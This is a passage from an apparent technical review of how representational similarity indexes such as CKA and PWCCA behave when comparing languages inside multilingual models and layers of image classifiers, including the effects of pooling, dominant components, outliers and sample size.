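Muller and colleagues represented each sentence by the average of its token vectors (mean pooling), leaving out special tokens such as CLS. They then computed linear CKA on 1,000 translated sentence pairs. Between English and Russian, CKA rose to about 0.78 at layer 5 and then declined. Other languages followed the same trend, both in the pretrained model and in versions fine-tuned on three tasks.

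They supported this with an experiment that doesn't use a similarity index. They replaced the pretrained weights of two neighbouring layers with random ones, fine-tuned the whole model on an English task, and tested it on English and on other languages. If the replaced layers matter specifically for transfer between languages, performance should drop more in the other languages than in English. The table gives the results for parsing, scored as the percentage of words for which the model correctly identifies both the word that each one depends on and the grammatical relation between the two.

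| Layers reset | Change in English score | Average change in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| None (actual scores) | 88.98 | 53.23 |
| 1–2 | −0.96 | −15.77 |
| 3–4 | −0.66 | −6.51 |
| 5–6 | −0.93 | −3.39 |
| 7–8 | −0.55 | −1.47 |
| 9–10 | +0.04 | +0.29 |
| 11–12 | −0.09 | +1.00 |

Resetting the first two layers lowered performance by less than one point in English and by almost 16 points in other languages. Fine-tuning on English can largely repair those layers for English, but it provides no Czech or Finnish text to repair them for those languages. Unfamiliar text in general doesn't explain the loss, since in a separate comparison the same reset lowered performance by 0.9 points on English literature and by 5.8 points on French translations of English test sentences.

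The results for the upper layers are more relevant to the dispute. When Muller and colleagues reset the top four layers together, the French parsing score was 69.3, compared with 68.9 without a reset. The new layers had learned only from English sentences, yet they worked as well on French as the layers they replaced. That would be hard to explain if the layers below arranged the two languages in unrelated ways. Resetting the bottom four layers instead lowered the French score to 37.3, while English fell only from 88.6 to 83.1.

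This is good evidence that English and French are compatible by about layer 8. It is weaker evidence for a rising trend, since the lower layers could matter only because they contain most of what the model has learned about French words. Muller and colleagues also found that languages with higher average CKA transferred better, with rank correlations of about 0.75 for parsing and part-of-speech tagging and 0.47 for recognizing names. (They describe these as correlations with the gap between English and the other language. Those should be negative, so they presumably subtracted in the other order.) They noticed that their results didn't match those of Singh and colleagues, pointed out that XNLI is a more demanding task, and left the question to future work.

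In 2022, Del and Fishel cited Wu and colleagues as further evidence that similarity first rises with depth. But Wu and colleagues, who used mean pooling and CKA on their own eight-layer models, report the highest similarity in the first few layers. The best depth also varied across their behavioural tests. In one, they took two models, each trained on one language, rotated a layer of one to fit the same layer of the other, and looked up translations of sentences, which worked best at lower layers. In another, they used a rotation to pass one model's output to task layers trained on English, and transfer was best from middle layers.

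Another of their experiments shows that the two languages need to share some layers. They trained models on English and a second language, with separate lower layers for each. Average XNLI accuracy in the second language fell by 3.4 points when the bottom three layers were separate and by 22.6 points when the bottom six were. Separating the word embeddings as well lowered accuracy in Russian and Chinese to about 35%, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. This explains how a model can learn to align languages, but it doesn't show at which layer they are most alike.

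### Two poolings and three indexes

The conflicting studies used different sentences, pooling methods and indexes, so a reader could not tell which difference mattered. In *Similarity of Sentence Representations in Multilingual LMs*, Del and Fishel (2021) varied the pooling and the index and held the rest fixed. They paired English with Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, Polish and French, using 10,000 translated examples per pair from the extended XNLI data that Singh and colleagues had released. They used the cased version of multilingual BERT, which distinguishes capital letters, whereas Singh and colleagues had used the uncased version. For SVCCA, they kept 20 components at every layer.

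| Pooling | PWCCA | SVCCA | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLS token | languages diverge with depth | converge | converge |
| Mean of all tokens | converge, but less clearly | converge | converge |

Languages diverge only when CLS pooling is combined with PWCCA. Del and Fishel then ran two checks to see whether that result can be trusted.

First they measured cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors and equals 1 when they point the same way. In the first five layers, the CLS vectors of an English sentence and its translation had a cosine close to 1, but so did those of an English sentence and a random foreign one. Cosine therefore can't separate translations from unrelated sentences in those layers. This doesn't explain the high PWCCA scores, because PWCCA centres the vectors, which removes the large average shared by vectors that all point in nearly the same direction.

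Their second check was a matching test. For each English sentence, they found the closest of the 10,000 foreign vectors and counted how often it belonged to the translation. With CLS vectors, accuracy was almost zero in layers 0 to 4, lower than with the vector of the sentence's first ordinary token. CLS overtook the first token in later layers but remained about 30 percentage points below mean pooling. So translations became easier to match by their CLS vectors with depth, while PWCCA on the same vectors fell.

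Two sets of vectors can share a structure and still fail the matching test, because the test is sensitive to rotation and the indexes are not. Suppose the French version of the four-sentence example from earlier is the English rectangle after a quarter turn, so that "The cat sleeps" moves from (3, 1) to (−1, 3) and "The cat slept" moves from (3, −1) to (1, 3). The French point closest to the English "The cat sleeps" is now "The cat slept". The other three sentences also get wrong matches, so accuracy is zero, yet PWCCA and CKA are both 1. The test is still relevant to transfer, where rotating one language's vectors does matter.

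### Why an early CLS vector is a poor summary

Much of the problem comes from how BERT builds its input. At layer 0, each token's vector depends only on the token itself, its position, and whether it belongs to the first or second sentence. The CLS token is always the same token in the same position, so its layer 0 vector is identical for every input in every language. No matching test can succeed on identical vectors, and centring turns them all into zeros, which leaves an index nothing to compare.

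From layer 1 on, attention lets each token's vector, including that of CLS, take in information from the rest of the input. But training only requires the CLS vector to be useful at the last layer, where the model uses it for next-sentence prediction. Del and Fishel argue that in earlier layers CLS is only slightly more than an ordinary token. Like every token, it contains some information about the rest of the sentence, but most of the sentence's content is spread over the other positions. Mean pooling collects that content at every layer. Fine-tuning on XNLI doesn't change this much, because the classifier also uses CLS only at the last layer. This may be why Singh and colleagues found the same fall after fine-tuning.

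PWCCA may have been so high in the early layers because the early CLS vectors vary slightly with features that translation preserves and that can be detected without understanding the sentence, such as its length, punctuation, numbers and names, and the position where the first sentence ends. PWCCA doesn't depend on the overall size of the variation, so even a tiny amount could produce a high score. The score would then fall as the CLS vector takes in more of the wording and grammar, which differ between languages. Nobody in this dispute tested this idea. One test would be to pair each English sentence with a foreign one that has the same length and punctuation but isn't its translation, and see whether early PWCCA stays high.

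### What the comparison leaves open

Del and Fishel's experiment shows that the fall occurs only when CLS pooling and PWCCA are used together. Their 2022 paper is inconsistent about this. In their review of earlier work, they write that the conflicting studies disagreed because one used CLS pooling and the other mean pooling. Later, arguing against CCA-type indexes, they write that merely changing the index brings the result into line with other work. Both statements are true of the table above, but a reader who saw only one would draw the wrong lesson about what to avoid.

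The experiment also doesn't show whether PWCCA falls because the canonical correlations themselves weaken or because their weights shift toward directions that were weakly correlated all along. Comparing PWCCA with SVCCA doesn't separate these explanations, because SVCCA both drops the weights and discards all but 20 components. It would help to measure plain CCA on all 768 directions and PWCCA on the 20 components that SVCCA keeps. If plain CCA also fell with depth, the weights would not be responsible. If PWCCA rose with depth once the weak components were removed, those components would be responsible for its fall.

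If the weak components are responsible, both trends could correctly describe the CLS vectors, as in the earlier example where French lost tense but kept topic. The languages would be growing more similar in the few directions with the most variance and less similar in the many directions with little. Singh and colleagues' finding would then be real for the CLS vector, but it wouldn't support their broader conclusion that BERT has no common space for different languages.

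Five of the six combinations show convergence, but CKA and SVCCA with 20 components both concentrate on the strongest directions, so their results aren't independent evidence. Del and Fishel say they recommend mean pooling with SVCCA or CKA because these choices agree best with behavioural studies. This is a sensible way to choose, but it means relying on the behavioural studies to determine which trend is right. It also makes later confirmations less informative. In 2022, Del and Fishel tested a new neuron-by-neuron index by checking that it reproduced the rise and fall in multilingual BERT, and would have rejected it otherwise. Finding the same shape in models with up to 10.7 billion parameters was therefore new evidence about those models but not about the index.

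The evidence against the divergence result is strong, mainly because Muller and colleagues found that layers that had learned only from English worked on French. There is much weaker evidence for a particular curve with a peak at a particular layer.

### What remains of the language-family tree

Singh and colleagues also used PWCCA to compare all 28 languages with one another at each layer, then clustered them into a tree by repeatedly joining the most similar languages or groups. The tree from layer 6 looks much like the one linguists draw. The Scandinavian languages form one group and the Romance languages another, though English is usually grouped with the Romance languages. From layer 6 on, Turkish, Azerbaijani, Uzbek and Kazakh form a group, even though the Kazakh text is in Cyrillic script.

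In the first five layers, the trees often don't group Kazakh with its relatives. These early trees almost exactly match a tree based only on how many subwords (the word pieces in BERT's vocabulary) two languages share. They may therefore reflect little more than shared spelling, but that can't easily explain why Kazakh joins its relatives in later layers.

The tree depends on which languages are most similar at one layer, so it doesn't depend on the trend across layers. Del and Fishel found many of the same families in 2021 with mean pooling and CKA, both in multilingual BERT and in XLM-R, a later multilingual model. In their tree, Estonian joins Finnish and then Hungarian, Latvian joins Lithuanian, and the Slavic languages are grouped together. The main exceptions are Hindi and Urdu, which have their own branch even though they are distantly related to most European languages. Del and Fishel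 note that the languages outside the main group mostly have little training text.

The tree doesn't support Singh and colleagues' conclusion that BERT divides its space into separate regions for different languages. A clustering algorithm returns a tree for any table of scores, even if all of them lie between 0.90 and 0.95. Related languages also look more alike when each has its own model, so that there is no common space to divide. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, compared models that had each learned a single language, with separate vocabularies and weights. CKA was 0.82 between the English and German models and 0.64 between the Chinese and Arabic ones. Across 36 language pairs, CKA tended to fall as syntactic distance grew (rank correlation −0.64). The family pattern probably reflects the languages, or translations between them,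 more than how BERT organizes its space.

### Rise and fall in current language models

Most current language models read from left to right, so each token has access only to the tokens before it. A marker at the start of the text can't summarize what follows, which rules out CLS pooling. Many studies average the token vectors instead. *LinguaMap* (2026) argues for averaging because languages split into tokens so differently that comparing them token by token adds noise. Another option is the last token, which has access to the whole input. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) uses last-token vectors and linear CKA to find the layer where languages agree most, as a candidate place to remove unwanted knowledge. The choice of pooling and index could then determine which part of a model gets edited.

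There is no standard index either. *LinguaMap* uses plain cosine similarity, while *Understanding LLMs' Cross-Lingual Context Retrieval* (2025) divides the cosine between translations by the cosine between different inputs in the same language, which corrects for vectors that all point the same way. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) tests five measures on African languages and includes CKA partly because of Del and Fishel's doubts about it. In *From Neurons to Semantics* (2025), SVCCA scores correlate with performance on three multilingual benchmarks at 0.91 to 0.94 on average, although the paper's own neuron-based score does better. These results don't establish how similarity changes with depth, because an index can rank languages correctly and still give a misleading curve across layers.

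The most useful recent test of the old dispute is *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (Leino and Tiedemann, 2026), which combines PWCCA with mean pooling. Leino and Tiedemann trained four 24-layer models on English and Finnish and compared 20,000 translated sentence pairs. PWCCA rose slowly, then quickly, stayed near 0.7 until layer 22, and then dropped slightly. These scores were far higher than for shuffled pairs or an untrained model. PWCCA can therefore show languages converging clearly, which fits the view that the earlier result depended on CLS pooling. However, the models and languages differ from those of Singh and colleagues, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pooling.

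Leino and Tiedemann also found that cosine similarity rose and fell with depth for both translations and, in much the same way, random English–Finnish pairs. Translations had a higher cosine than random pairs even in the untrained model, perhaps because names and other strings are the same in both languages. Plotting only the cosine of translations would have produced the expected curve without showing that it was partly unrelated to translation.

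In *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs*, Bandarkar, Hu and colleagues (2026) use an index they call SoftCKA, which avoids pooling by measuring the similarity between every token of a sentence and every token of its translation. It then compares the result with the same calculation within each language. Unlike ordinary CKA, SoftCKA measures distances between the two languages directly, so rotating only one language's representations would change the score. This makes it better suited to comparing two languages that pass through the same neurons. In conventional models such as Qwen3 and Granite 4.0, the average SoftCKA between English and 13 other languages rose smoothly toward the middle layers and declined in the last ones.

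The curve was jagged in hybrid models, which replace most of their attention layers with recurrent layers that carry a compressed summary of the text so far. SoftCKA changed abruptly around each remaining full-attention layer, most of all at the first. Bandarkar and colleagues cite the smooth curves in conventional models as support for their index, because other methods had found the same shape, but they acknowledge that smoothness can't prove the index correct. The jagged curves suggest that the smooth rise and fall depends on architecture.

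Mean pooling and CKA can also fail to show a rise in similarity between languages in conventional models. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, used mean pooling and CKA with an RBF kernel on models including Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Similarity was highest in the early layers and fell with depth, as Singh and colleagues had found with other choices. The inputs were colour names, such as "dark green", usually one to three words long. People had named the colours in their own languages, so the researchers matched the inputs by colour and not by translation. With so little text, a few shared or borrowed words might account for much of the early similarity, and there may be less for the middle layers to bring together.

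Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, dispute the idea that the middle layers are neutral between languages. They averaged the vectors of Portuguese, Spanish and French sentences in Llama 3.2 1B to get a centre for each language, then checked which centre each sentence was closest to. At layers 1, 8 and 16, between 98% and 99% of sentences were closest to the centre of their own language. At these layers, 0.8%, 1.5% and 0.0% of Portuguese sentences were closest to the Spanish centre, so mixing was only slightly greater in the middle.

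This result is compatible with high CKA in the middle layers, because centring removes any fixed offset between languages. Leino and Tiedemann saw English and Finnish sentences overlap in the middle layers, but their plots show only the first two principal components and would miss a language difference in any other direction. Martins and Dunn rescaled every dimension to the same variance, which gives weak directions more influence. Their finding is evidence against calling the middle layers "language-agnostic", but sentences and their translations could still have similar relations to other sentences there.

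*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) gives one explanation of how both can be true. Each layer adds to the output of the layer before, so information about the input language carries forward even if the middle layers don't use it. The study removes the part of each layer that is predictable from the previous one and compares what remains. After this removal, English sentences and their Romanian or Polish translations look more alike at most layers of Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B, on an index of whether close neighbours in one language are also close in the other. In experiments on an artificial language, mKNN gave comparable results.

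Zhou and colleagues found that CKA between their single-language models stayed nearly flat across layers under three kinds of pooling, which suggests that the usual curve has something to do with several languages passing through the same network. Pooling mattered much more than depth. Averaged over all pairs at the last layer, CKA was 0.70 with mean pooling and 0.76 when later tokens counted for more, but 0.36 when they compared individual words with their translations. The last figure uses words instead of sentences, so it reflects a change in the inputs as well as in the pooling. Shuffling the pairs lowered the three scores to 0.15, 0.18 and 0.03.

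## How a few strong directions or unusual inputs can decide the score

In multilingual BERT, representations of different languages became less similar in deeper layers according to PWCCA, but more similar according to CKA. In 2022, Del and Fishel described a model in which the indexes disagreed in the opposite direction, with CKA scores between languages falling almost to zero halfway through the network while PWCCA and SVCCA scores stayed fairly high.

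### A model in which CKA falls to zero

Del and Fishel trained three versions of XLM-R from scratch on 50 million sentences in English, French, Estonian and Bulgarian. The versions differ only in where they normalize activations, which means rescaling each token's vector to a standard size. Post-LN, the original design, normalizes after adding a sublayer's output to its input. Pre-LN normalizes before the addition, as does Normformer, which also has extra normalization steps inside each layer. They then fine-tuned each version on the English part of XNLI and measured its accuracy in three languages.

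| Version | English | French | Bulgarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-LN | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Pre-LN | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Normformer | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

All three versions transfer about equally well. CKA between languages, computed with mean pooling on 10,000 translated sentence pairs, was fairly high at every layer in the first two versions. In Normformer it rose until layer 5, dropped sharply at layer 6 and stayed near zero through the last layer. A second Normformer, trained from different starting weights, gave the same curve. But in those upper layers PWCCA and SVCCA were about 0.5 to 0.8, and for more than half of the English sentences, the closest of the 10,000 French vectors was that of the translation.

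Del and Fishel argue mainly from transfer, but the matching test is better evidence against the low CKA scores. In the fine-tuned Normformer, CKA was low for the mean-pooled vectors of layers 6 to 11 but high for the last layer's CLS vector, the only one the XNLI classifier uses directly. Good transfer is therefore consistent with the low scores. The matching test contradicts them because it found translations using the same pooled vectors that CKA had scored near zero.

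Del and Fishel suspect that CKA's eigenvalue weights, its denominator or both explain the low score. They suggest that the dominant components within each language may inflate the denominator. This can't be the whole explanation, because if English and French had the same dominant component, it would inflate the numerator just as much and CKA would be close to 1. A score near zero means that the strongest components of the two languages vary across sentences in different ways. Del and Fishel did not examine the components to check this.

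### Average neuron-wise correlation

Their alternative index, average neuron-wise correlation (ANC), compares each neuron's activations on the English sentences with the same neuron's activations on the translations:

ANC = (1/p) Σᵢ |corr(xᵢ, yᵢ)|

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the i-th columns of X and Y, and p is the number of neurons. In the four-sentence example, ANC is 1 for the stretched rectangle, because topic and tense each stay in their own neuron. It is 0 after a quarter turn, which moves topic into the tense neuron and tense into the topic neuron, although CCA and CKA are both 1. ANC therefore makes sense only within one model, where the neurons correspond.

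In Normformer, ANC rose and then declined moderately, much as in the other two versions. ANC gives every neuron the same weight because a correlation doesn't depend on a neuron's variance. A few very active neurons therefore can't pull the score down to zero. Researchers can also see which neurons lower the score. This is hard with CCA or CKA because both mix the neurons together.

ANC is less suited to measuring cross-lingual transfer than Del and Fishel suggest. If a neuron is twice as active in French as in English, or differs by a constant offset, its activations in the two languages still have a correlation of 1, but a classifier trained on English would receive different values from it in French. Del and Fishel take the absolute value of each correlation because the next layer can reverse a sign with a negative weight. That reasoning holds for two networks with separate weights, but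 when both languages pass through the same weights, the network can't reverse the sign for French alone, so signed correlations would be a stricter test.

### What a single sentence can do

In a hypothetical example, one unusual sentence per language produces the Normformer pattern. Suppose English and French have identical representations of 10,000 sentence pairs, with 100 uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, and every sentence lies 1 unit from the centre. Now add a neuron to each that is active for only one sentence, with an activation of 100 on sentence 17 in English and on sentence 4,302 in French.

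Mean CCA is 0.99, since 100 of the 101 canonical correlations are still 1. ANC is also 0.99 and PWCCA is at least 0.91. The matching test succeeds for every pair except 17 and 4,302, but CKA falls from 1 to 0.01.

The added neuron holds half of the variance in each language, but CKA depends on squared eigenvalues. In the English table of dot products, the entry for sentence 17 with itself is about 10,000, and its square makes up 99% of the table's total sum of squares. A different entry similarly dominates the French table, so CKA is close to zero. The effect grows quickly with the neuron's activation. CKA is still 0.99 if the activation is 10 instead of 100, but falls to 0.55 at 30.

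One extreme sentence can also raise the score. If the same sentence is extreme in both languages, CKA is 0.99 even when the two languages' representations of the other 9,999 sentences are unrelated.

A few extreme sentences may explain why Normformer's CKA is close to zero, but so could a strong direction that varies across all sentences, in a different way in each language. Such a direction would also disturb most of the matches, so the matching accuracy of over 50% is slight evidence for the first explanation.

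Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved a general result of this kind. They take a centred representation X and make a copy in which some inputs move a distance c in one direction, while a fraction ρ of the inputs, the set S, stays in place. As c grows, CKA between X and the copy approaches

ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖m‖²/s · √D

Here m is the average of the rows in S, s is the average squared length of all rows of X, and D = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ² is the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions the variance spreads over. When c is very large, the copy's table of dot products only distinguishes the inputs that moved from those that didn't, and CKA measures how much of the variation in X follows that split.

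The formula also covers a single outlier, because after centring, moving one point away from the rest is the same as moving the rest away from it. With 10,000 inputs, a participation ratio of 100, and an outlier that started at an ordinary distance from the centre, the limit is 0.001.

### Large changes in CKA with little change in behaviour

Davari and colleagues first tested this on artificial data. They drew 10,000 points from a 1,000-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 and another 10,000 from a second cube next to it. They then shifted the second cube in a random direction and compared all 20,000 points before and after the shift. Distances within each cube stayed the same, but linear CKA fell below 0.2 once the shift reached about 11 units, slightly less than the typical distance between two points in the same cube. RBF CKA fell similarly, except with a very narrow kernel that takes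 only close neighbours into account.

They repeated the test on a nine-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In the layer before the output, they shifted the activations for all images of one class in a direction that didn't cross the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and altered activations fell to about zero, yet the same linear classifier sorted both versions with over 90% accuracy. Shifting the activations for just one of 10,000 images also lowered CKA, but they had to be moved much farther.

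In these tests, the researchers moved the points by hand. They also retrained a network using an objective with two terms. One kept the network's outputs close to the original ones, and the other pushed the table of CKA scores between its layers toward a chosen target.

| Target for linear CKA between layers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9% |
| First and last layer as similar as possible | 85.4% |
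| All layers as similar as possible | 85.5% |
| All layers as dissimilar as possible | 85.4% |

They could even make the heat map of scores resemble a Christmas tree or a carrot, with accuracies of 85.3% to 85.7%. When they plotted the last hidden layer of the network whose layers had become similar, part of one class had moved far away from everything else. Gradient descent had produced the transformation from the theorem, although the objective did not require it.

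These experiments show that CKA doesn't measure function, but not that it measured the activations wrongly, since part of a class really had moved. Davari and colleagues write that they don't mean to cast doubt on CKA in general and that such transformations may never arise in many applications. Ordinary networks aren't trained to produce strange CKA scores, but ordinary training does produce extreme inputs in some of them, which increases the risk of such scores.

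### The block pattern in large image classifiers

*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) computed CKA between all pairs of layers in ResNets, a common family of image classifiers. As the networks became deeper or wider, a large block of consecutive layers appeared that all had very high scores with one another. Smaller networks developed the same kind of block when trained on fewer images, so the block depends on a network's size relative to its training data.

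The first principal component explained a large share of the variance in each layer of the block and was nearly the same from layer to layer. As that share approaches 100%, CKA approaches ⟨u₁, v₁⟩², the squared correlation between the two layers' first components. Deleting the first component from each layer made the block almost disappear.

The same component lowered the similarity scores between networks. In networks trained from different starting weights, layers outside the block were fairly similar, but layers inside it were very dissimilar. Even when a block appears in every large network, its content differs each time.

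In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) traced the component to a small group of images. Most test images had small values on it, but a few had values orders of magnitude larger than the median. In one network these were images with blue backgrounds, and in another with the same architecture they were images with white backgrounds. Plain blue images, made by filling the frame with the colour of one corner pixel, activated the first network even more strongly than the photographs they came from. Plain white images activated it much less.

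The researchers removed the 10% of images with the largest values and recomputed CKA. The block vanished in all three training runs they examined, and in one run removing 1% was enough. It also vanished with other kernels, although it had been strongest with linear CKA.

The block is more than an artefact, because the layers do pass on the same component and background colour is a real property of the images. Tests that don't use CKA also suggest that these layers contribute little to the classification. Classifiers trained on each layer barely improved from one layer to the next inside the block, and the researchers could delete some of its layers with little loss of accuracy. But it is misleading to say that these layers have almost the same representation if that stops being true when 100 of the 10,000 test images are removed.

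The dominant component was also unnecessary for accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues added a training penalty for any layer whose first component explained more than 20% of the variance. The penalty eliminated the block without lowering accuracy, and slightly raised accuracy on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. It also made separately trained networks more similar to one another. Randomly altering the colours of the training images weakened the block too. All of these networks were large relative to their training data, and the researchers caution that language models, which learn from far bigger and more varied datasets, need separate study.

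### Raising the score of random data

In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) tested how much of a representation can be missing while its score is still high. They started with random numbers and adjusted them step by step to raise their similarity to recordings from monkeys' brains. The recordings came from five experiments. In two of these, the monkeys saw coloured moving dots and had to respond to either the colour or the motion, depending on a cue. As the score rose, the researchers checked how well a decoder could recover variables such as the cue from the artificial data.

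On the dots recording from the frontal eye field, CKA came close to its maximum of 1 while the decoder still recovered the cue less accurately from the artificial data than from the real recording. The same happened with linear regression without regularization or cross-validation. No single threshold for a good score worked across indexes or datasets. On the dots recording from the prefrontal cortex, the score at which the artificial data held most of the information about the cue ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the index. For a score based on Procrustes distance, this threshold was above 0.5 on the prefrontal recording and above 0.8 on the frontal eye field recording.

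Cloos and colleagues explain the difference by replacing one principal component with random noise of the same variance and comparing the result with the original. If the component's eigenvalue is λₖ, then approximately

CKA = 1 − λₖ²/Σᵢλᵢ²

1 − d²/2 = 1 − λₖ/Σᵢλᵢ

where d is the Procrustes distance after scaling to unit norm. For a component with 10% of the variance next to one with 90%, CKA falls to 0.99 and the Procrustes-based score to 0.90. This is what happened to tense at the deep layer of the four-sentence table. The formulas closely matched the scores that the researchers measured on all five recordings.

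They also adjusted artificial data toward two target scores at once to see which combinations are possible. On the frontal eye field recording, a high Procrustes-based score guaranteed a high CKA score, but a high CKA score could occur with a wide range of Procrustes-based scores. A pair that scores high on CKA and low on Procrustes probably matches only in its strongest components.

Because the researchers built these data to score well, the results show what can be true of data with a high score, but not how often trained networks have this problem. But the choice of index also affected their comparison of real models. They trained recurrent networks (which process a sequence one step at a time) on the dots task, using three architectures and three activation functions, and compared them with the two dots recordings. The indexes ranked different networks as most similar to the brain data.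 They also differed on whether most networks scored higher than the baselines, which were altered copies of the recordings. A claim that one architecture is more brain-like than another can therefore depend on the index.

*How aligned are different alignment metrics?* reports a broader disagreement.

A 2024 analysis compared benchmarks for vision models and found that scores based on brain recordings correlated only weakly, and sometimes negatively, with scores based on human behaviour. The benchmarks also differ in data and tasks, so the choice of index is only one possible cause of the disagreement.

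### Finding the cause of a disagreement

When CKA and a CCA-type index disagree about a pair of representations, a few inexpensive checks can show which directions or inputs are responsible.

The first check is to plot the eigenvalues of both representations, along with the canonical correlations and the variance that each canonical direction explains. If one eigenvalue is far larger than the rest in both representations, CKA will be close to ⟨u₁, v₁⟩², so it mostly shows whether the two strongest components match. High canonical correlations on directions with little variance would explain a high CCA score next to a low CKA score. Kornblith and colleagues suggest a more detailed plot that uses the components uᵢ of X. Multiplying uᵢ by the matrix XXᵀ only scales it by λᵢ, while multiplying it by YYᵀ shows how strongly Y varies along the same pattern and whether Y mixes that pattern with others.

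The second check is to delete the strongest component from each representation, recompute CKA, and repeat with the strongest two, five and ten. If the score rises sharply after the first deletion, it was low because the dominant components didn't match. If it falls sharply, a match between them had been keeping it high, as in the block pattern. If it hardly changes, the agreement or disagreement extends over many components. An alternative to deleting the components is to set the largest eigenvalues equal to the others, which keeps the components' content but removes their extra weight.

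It is best to report the whole curve of the score against the number of deletions. After each deletion another component becomes the strongest, so a researcher who can choose when to stop can often get the answer they prefer.

A dominant component can come from a few extreme inputs or from a pattern that runs through all of them. To tell these apart, one can remove the inputs farthest from the centre in either representation, along with their counterparts in the other, then centre both again and recompute the score. Removing the same number of random inputs provides a control. If only removing the extreme inputs changes the score, those inputs are responsible and worth inspecting. They may be formatting errors, or they may share a feature, like the blue backgrounds. If deleting the component changes the score but removing inputs doesn't, the component probably reflects something that varies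 across the whole dataset, such as sentence length.

Canonical ridge, the penalized form of CCA described earlier, shows where the score changes between CCA and CKA. With a normalization from Kornblith and colleagues' appendix, the canonical ridge score is CKA computed on partly whitened representations. In the example with one extreme sentence per language, the ordinary components have eigenvalues of 100 and the extreme component has one of 10,000.

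| κ | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 (mean squared CCA) | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 |
| Very large (CKA) | 0.01 |

The score drops most between κ = 100 and κ = 10,000, as the ordinary components lose weight relative to the extreme one. A steep change like this points to a gap in the eigenvalues and identifies the components above the gap as the cause. A gradual change means that components of many sizes contribute. The dependence on κ is a drawback for anyone reporting a single score, but here it helps the researcher find which components affect the score.

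In the extreme-sentence example, removing either the first component or the two sentences would bring CKA back to about 1. The same checks on Normformer's upper layers would show whether its near-zero scores have a similar cause. For the CLS vectors of multilingual BERT, where CKA rose with depth and PWCCA fell, one could remove the strongest components and see whether CKA still rises.

### When the strong components are the ones that matter

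None of these checks shows that the score without the dominant component is the right one. A component may be strong because of training. When Kornblith and colleagues compared two separately trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, the last layer before the output had 64 neurons, but the networks shared only about ten dimensions there, the same as the number of classes. These dimensions were mostly the largest components, and they probably carry the distinctions between classes. If so, an index that gives all 64 directions equal weight would mostly measure something other than what the networks learned to do.

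*Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) compared linear CKA and Procrustes distance, which both give strong components more weight, with linear predictivity, which measures how well a linear regression predicts one representation from the other. Linear CKA and Procrustes distance separated trained from untrained models well and followed differences in behaviour more closely than linear predictivity did.

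Still, a component's variance does not reliably indicate its importance. The image classifiers performed just as well when training suppressed their dominant component, and random data could match the strongest components of a brain recording without carrying all the information about the animal's task. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt found that CKA can fail to detect the deletion of weaker components that a classifier needs.

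A researcher can test whether a component matters for a given question. One way is to train one classifier for the distinction of interest on the strongest components alone, and another on everything else. If the second does as well as the first, the distinction can be recovered without the strong components. But a classifier can find information that the network never uses, so a better test is to remove the component while the network is running and see whether the network's outputs change. In Normformer, for example, removing the dominant component from layer 6 and measuring French accuracy again would show whether transfer depends on it. If accuracy stayed at 0.72, there would be little reason to let that component determine the similarity score for the two languages.

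## How sample size, layer width and searching over layers raise the scores

Two matrices of independent random numbers, each with 1,024 rows and 768 columns, have a linear CKA of about 0.43 and a mean squared CCA of about 0.75, even though neither has a dominant direction or extreme input. Any two lists of numbers correlate a little by chance, and both indexes add up squared correlations, which can't cancel out. An index's score for unrelated representations is called its null baseline. This baseline depends on the index, the number of inputs and the width of the layer (its number of neurons), so a difference between two scores may only reflect a difference between their baselines.

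The inputs that matter here are those used to compare the representations, not those used to train the networks. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (Umar and Laio, 2026) found that training data also affects similarity. Training data does this by changing the representations themselves.

### When a layer has as many neurons as there are inputs

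The problem is worst for indexes that are unchanged by any invertible linear transformation, such as CCA. Kornblith and colleagues proved that these indexes can't distinguish representations once there are at least as many neurons as inputs. Suppose X and Y each have n rows (inputs) and p columns (neurons), where p is at least n, and no row in either matrix is a linear combination of the other rows. Then X and Y have the same similarity score with any third representation Z.

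1. Add p − n rows to X, at right angles to its existing rows and to one another. The result, X′, is a square matrix that has an inverse. Do the same with Y to get Y′.
2. Let A = X′⁻¹Y′. Both factors are invertible, so A is too.
3. Then X′A = Y′. The first n rows of this equation are XA = Y, so an invertible change turns X into Y.
4. The index ignores such changes, so s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

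X and Y were arbitrary, so every such representation gets the same score against Z. Centring lowers the threshold by one neuron, because the last row of a centred matrix is always minus the sum of the others. For the four sentences about cats and banks, three neurons would be enough. At the deep layer, French had lost tense and mean CCA had fallen to 0.5. If each language had one more neuron, with any centred pattern that wasn't a linear combination of its first two, mean CCA would be 1 despite the loss of tense in French.

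Kornblith and colleagues point out that some convolutional networks have layers with more neurons than the training set has examples. They write that it would be odd for a similarity index to need more data than training did.

CCA becomes unreliable well before this point. Centred lists of 1,024 numbers form a space of 1,023 dimensions, so any two 768-dimensional subspaces of it must share at least 768 + 768 − 1,023 = 513 dimensions. At least 513 of the 768 canonical correlations are therefore exactly 1, even for random numbers.

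### The baselines of CCA, CKA and mKNN

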